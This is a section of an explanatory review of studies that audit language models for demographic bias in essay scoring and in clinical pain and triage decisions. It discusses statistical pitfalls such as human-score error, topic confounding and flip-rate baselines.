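A hiring audit can change the name on a résumé and keep everything else the same. This is rarely possible with essays, because the writing being scored also reveals the student's background. Native and non-native speakers of English differ in grammar and vocabulary, so a difference between their average scores could reflect bias, a real difference in quality, or both.

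Researchers usually deal with this by subtracting the human score from the model's score for each essay, then comparing the average difference across groups. This cancels out the model's overall severity, even when it is as large as in Sunkavalli's study, but errors in the human scores can remain.

### How human errors enter the gap

Suppose group A's essays deserve an average score of 4 and group B's an average of 3. A negative gap would then make the model appear to favour group B.

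| Case | Human scores, A and B | Model scores, A and B | Model minus human, A and B | Apparent gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are fair | 4.0, 3.0 | 4.0, 3.0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Humans mark B down by 0.2 | 4.0, 2.8 | 4.0, 3.0 | 0, +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Humans and model both mark B down by 0.2 | 4.0, 2.8 | 4.0, 2.8 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Model pulls every score halfway towards 3.5 | 4.0, 3.0 | 3.75, 3.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.5 |

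In the second case a fair model looks biased, and in the third the model's bias doesn't show. In the last case the model treats essays of the same quality alike, but it gives weak essays extra credit, and group B wrote more of them.

Random errors in the human scores average out of this subtraction, but not if the researcher compares only essays with the same human score, which is a common way to control for quality. Suppose the human scores have a reliability of 0.8 within each group and average 4 for group A and 3 for group B. Group A essays that humans scored 3.5 are below their group's average, so some were probably scored too low, and their expected quality is 4 + 0.8 × (3.5 − 4) = 3.6. Group B essays with the same score are above their group's average, and their expected quality is 3 + 0.8 × (3.5 − 3) = 3.4. A model that judged every essay perfectly would therefore show a gap of 0.2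 in favour of group A. In general, this false gap equals (1 − reliability) × the difference between the groups' averages.

### Differential rater functioning

Educational testers call it differential rater functioning when a rater is more severe with one group than with another. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured it in nine language models with a Rasch model, a standard tool of test theory. For each step up the scale, the model predicts the odds that a rater chooses category k over the category below:

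log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − κ(k) − β(j, g)

For an essay, θ(n) would be the quality of text n and δ(i) the difficulty of criterion i. The term α(j) is rater j's severity, and κ(k) is how hard it is to reach category k. The last term, β(j, g), is the extra severity that rater j applies to group g. If β is 0.3, the odds of the higher category fall by about a quarter, so a 50 percent chance of getting a 4 instead of a 3 drops to 43 percent.

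Sachdeva and Boudol applied the statistical model to hate speech, grouping comments by the people they attacked rather than by who wrote them. Nine language models rated 5,990 comments. Of the 126 group terms (nine language models times 14 groups), 82 were statistically significant. All nine rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than it predicted.

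Generalizability theory estimates how much the gap varies from one rater to another. The Rasch model also estimates each rater's gap. It measures the gap in log-odds, which the ends of the scale distort less than they distort points. It also works well with incomplete data, such as when each human rater reads only a few texts.

In the Rasch model, as in a G-study, a bias that every rater shares appears as a real difference between texts. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed θ at values estimated from human ratings, so their group terms describe how the models differ from humans, and any human bias is part of the standard the models are compared against.

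A study that uses only one instruction also can't separate the model's effect on the group term from the instruction's. Reversing the order of the questions nearly halved GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing a more hateful category. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this on a separate set of 70 comments and estimated the group terms only under the original order, so reversing the order might change those terms too.

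### Non-native writers and GPT-4o

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score 5,592 argumentative essays on six topics, taken from a collection of more than 25,000 by American school students. Non-native speakers of English wrote 561 of the 5,592 essays. In a separate session, GPT-4o guessed from each essay whether the writer was a native speaker.

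Among writers whom GPT-4o classified correctly, the errors in its scores, relative to human scores, were 0.213 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a scale from 1 to 6. Among the other writers, the errors were 0.044 points smaller for non-native speakers. In a regression, correct classification shifted this gap by 0.502 points, with a standard error of 0.074. Some of the average errors in the regression are negative, so it must use signed errors, but Yang and colleagues don't state whether a positive error means the score was too high or too low.

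The study handled prompt wording better than most. GPT-4o scored the essays at temperature zero under five paraphrases of the prompt, written by other language models, and the researchers averaged the results. They don't report how much the gap varied between paraphrases. By the tipping-point formula for five wordings, the shift of 0.502 would stay significant unless its standard deviation across wordings exceeded about 0.55 points.

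The topic of the essay is a bigger problem. Adding two of the published coefficients gives the difference in average error between correctly classified non-native and native writers:

| Topic | Non-native essays | Difference in error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 26 | −0.21 |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 60 | −0.19 |
| Cell phones at school | 32 | +0.37 |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 37 | −0.03 |
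| Community service | 32 | +0.23 |
| Distance learning | 374 | +0.24 |
| All topics together | 561 | +0.42 |

The figure for all topics together is larger than for any single topic. This is probably because two thirds of the non-native essays were about distance learning, compared with 22 percent of the native ones, and GPT-4o's errors on that topic were unusually large for native writers too. The combined figure therefore partly compares topics instead of writers. The differences for the six topics average only 0.07 points. If we treat the topics as a sample, the 95 percent interval for that average runs from −0.19 to 0.33.

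The results also don't show that recognising a writer as non-native causes the error. The essays GPT-4o recognises as non-native are probably those with the most language mistakes, and it may misjudge such essays whoever wrote them. In one of the study's measures, a difference remains after controlling for the human score. Yang and colleagues treat the human scores as correct, but errors in those scores would leave some difference even if the model were fair.

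They found little sign of a gender gap. GPT-4o declined to guess the writer's gender for about nine essays in ten.

### Exam essays by age and race

Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?*, compared closed models, such as GPT-4, with openly downloadable ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Their bias analysis used 2,466 texts from a Cambridge exam for learners of English. Eight models scored the texts using one prompt with three scored examples, and the researchers report no repeated runs. They rescaled all scores to a 0 to 1 range, subtracted the model's score from the human one, and compared writers up to age 25 with older ones, and Asian writers with everyone else.

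The differences were close to zero for letters and argumentative essays but reached 5 percent for commentaries and suggestions, depending on the model. Chance may explain much of that, because there were few suggestions. They came from two groups of exam questions with 377 texts in total, some of which were other kinds of text. Oketch and colleagues describe the differences as mild and the open and closed models as comparable, but they give no intervals or equivalence test for the gaps. Across the exam texts and a second set of essays, GPT-4's scores differed from the human scores by 0.16 on average, about three times the largest group difference.

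The human scores are also an uncertain standard. Oketch and colleagues treat them as ground truth but mention that each candidate received a composite score for two pieces of writing, so the score for a letter may partly reflect the other piece. Because all the candidates were learning English, a difference between Asian and other writers could also come from their first languages.

### European and East Asian first languages

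Gayed (2026) examined first languages directly in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, using essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for university admission. There were 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. Gayed further trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 480 human-scored essays, then used it to score each of the 12,100 TOEFL essays once, at temperature zero and with one instruction.

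The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed compared the model's scores within each band. Essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher than those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. Among essays that humans had placed in the low band, the model put 52 percent of the European writers' essays in a higher band, compared with 34 percent of the East Asian writers'.

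Gayed ruled out the possibility that the model gave higher scores to writers whose language group had supplied more of its training essays. Korean and Spanish writers had supplied almost the same number (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean writers below the average for their band and Spanish writers above it.

The bands may explain part of the gap. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and European writers may cluster near the top of it. If human scores follow a normal distribution in each region, the shares of essays in each band imply that European writers averaged about half a point higher overall. A difference of about 0.09 points would then remain within the medium band, even with perfect human scores. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.8, the false gap would be about 0.17 points, roughly half of the gap Gayed found.

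The reliability of the human scores would have to be about 0.4 to explain the whole gap in the medium band, which is implausibly low for essays marked by at least two trained raters. So the model probably gives European writers some advantage, unless the human raters were stricter with them than with East Asian writers. Gayed cites a study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a different model was also most lenient with German writers. But that study used essays from the same collection, so the agreement doesn't show that the pattern holds for other exams.

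A test that changed only the style and kept the content fixed wouldn't need a human standard. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests writing style this way in essays, mathematics and programming, without demographic labels. Mathematics gives the clearest test because a correct solution stays correct in clumsy English, whereas style is part of what the rater should score in an essay.

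### Pain management

Medical cases also allow matched pairs, because researchers can change a patient's race while keeping the symptoms the same. Young and Matthews did this in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of OpenAI's GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and several other models. They described each patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, using either an explicit label or a name, and compared every answer with the one for a White man with the same symptoms.

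The first study gave six cases to four open models. The second added 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a 2021 dataset on bias in pain treatment, and tested 24 configurations of 17 models. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid and, for Q-Pain, at which dose. All of them ran at a temperature of 0.7, three times on each Q-Pain case and five times on each case in the other set. Each set had only one instruction.

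Of 1,386 comparisons in the second study, 25 had a p-value below 0.05. We would expect about 69 if no group differed, though this figure is approximate because the comparisons overlap. None of the 25 remained significant after a correction for the whole study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's when the prompt stated their race.

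That advantage depends on the configuration. All six results came from explicit labels. When a name signalled race, DeepSeek still rated Black men's pain 0.14 points higher with reasoning off, but turning reasoning on lowered the difference by 0.21 points and reversed its direction.

The pain ratings were equivalent within one point for every group, which is strong evidence of near-equal treatment. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of the 238 differences were equivalent to zero even within a quarter of a point, and the largest was 0.17 points. By the same formula as for the hiring ratings, the variation between wordings would need a standard deviation of about 0.5 points to undo the one-point result. But one point is a generous margin. With a margin of a quarter of a point, a standard deviation of 0.05 points would undo the result for DeepSeek's ratings of Black men.

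The findings on opioid decisions are less certain. On the Q-Pain cases, the data could rule out only differences in offer rates above about 16 percentage points for every model and group. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered White men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so they had little room to offer one more often to anyone else. The clinician's answer was to offer the lower dose in all 50 cases, so the audit can't show whether models wrongly refuse some patients when the right decision is less obvious.

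Two details of the audit are useful to anyone designing another. In a pilot, the cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and two models copied it every time. A copied number can't show bias, so Young and Matthews removed the patients' ratings. In the main test, Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points above his but only 0.010 above those for Todd Walsh, the other name. If the study had used one name per group, it might have reported a racial gap.

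Other evidence also suggests that newer models treat pain more equally. Q-Pain found differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2025, Cameron Young and colleagues used 40 real cases and found no effect of race or sex in GPT-4 and Gemini. The studies used different prompts as well as different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of newer training.

### Repeated runs in medical audits

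Many medical audits report a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the patient's group changes. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often decisions change when the text stays the same. They put each of 16 invented patients through a simulated visit, from triage to prescription, ten times. In Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7 percent of the paired decisions differed. The rate was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for caution about controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

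As with irrelevant edits to a résumé, a flip rate no higher than this baseline doesn't rule out bias. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected flip rate = average rerun rate of the two groups + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model offers an opioid to 50 percent of White patients and 60 percent of Black patients, with the same probability for every case in a group. Two runs of the same prompt would disagree 50 percent of the time for a White patient and 48 percent of the time for a Black patient. The expected flip rate when only the patient's race changes is 50 percent, which is the average of those two rates (49 percent) plus the square of the difference between the groups' probabilities (one percentage point). This equals the rate for rerunning the White patient's prompt, even though the groups' chances of being offered an opioid differ by ten points.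 A signed comparison, which counts how many changes favour each group, would detect the difference given enough cases.

In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity altered answers about as often as repeating the same prompt did, so by this formula the result provides little evidence about bias.

The same problem affects *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), which added six descriptions of race and sex to 150 medical questions and compared six models' answers with their answers to the original questions. According to Young and Matthews, 20.3 percent of the answers changed. That is within the range Bellibatlu and colleagues found for answers that changed on reruns, although the tasks differ. Adding any description, regardless of its content, may also have caused some of the changes.

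Omar and colleagues provide better evidence of an actual gap. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the 2025 study varied 31 social and demographic labels across 1,000 emergency cases and found systematic differences in urgency, imaging and referrals to mental health care. The researchers also ran 100 cases five times on nine models and found no significant difference between repetitions. Individual decisions may still have changed often between runs, but an average gap only requires the overall pattern to stay stable. The repeated runs don't show whether the pattern would hold under another instruction.

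In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used one prompt template with randomness switched off, so they did not measure variation across runs or prompts. The template told the models to ignore race, language and insurance. The results therefore apply to models given that instruction, and a hospital that leaves it out would need its own test. In Vohra and Ravikiran's triage ratings, where only names varied, the gap between Black and White patients was close to zero.

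### The verdicts for essays and medicine

The verdict scale is the same as for hiring.

| Finding | Source | Facets varied | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o makes larger errors for non-native writers whom it recognises | Yang and colleagues | Essays, topics, five wordings | Depends on configuration: the topic | The same direction within most topics |
| Models score exam essays similarly across age and race | Oketch and colleagues | Essays, text types, models | Little difference under one configuration; equal treatment not established | An equivalence test with more commentaries and suggestions |
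| European writers score above East Asian writers in the same human band | Gayed | Essays, topics | Holds under one configuration, otherwise untested; human error may explain about half | Exact human scores, other models and other instructions |
| Pain ratings differ by less than one point between groups | Young and Matthews | Cases, cues, runs, models, reasoning | Holds under one wording per set of cases, otherwise untested | A spread between wordings above 0.5 points |
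| Opioid decisions don't differ between groups | Young and Matthews | Cases, cues, runs, models, reasoning | Not significant after correction; equal treatment not established | More cases in which the right decision is unclear |
| Some models favour Black patients slightly | Young and Matthews | Cases, cues, runs, models, reasoning | Depends on configuration: the model, cue and reasoning setting | The same advantage under names and several wordings |
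| Descriptions of race and sex change a fifth of medical answers | *Beyond Accuracy* | Questions, descriptions, models | A group gap is not established | Repeated runs and a signed comparison between groups |
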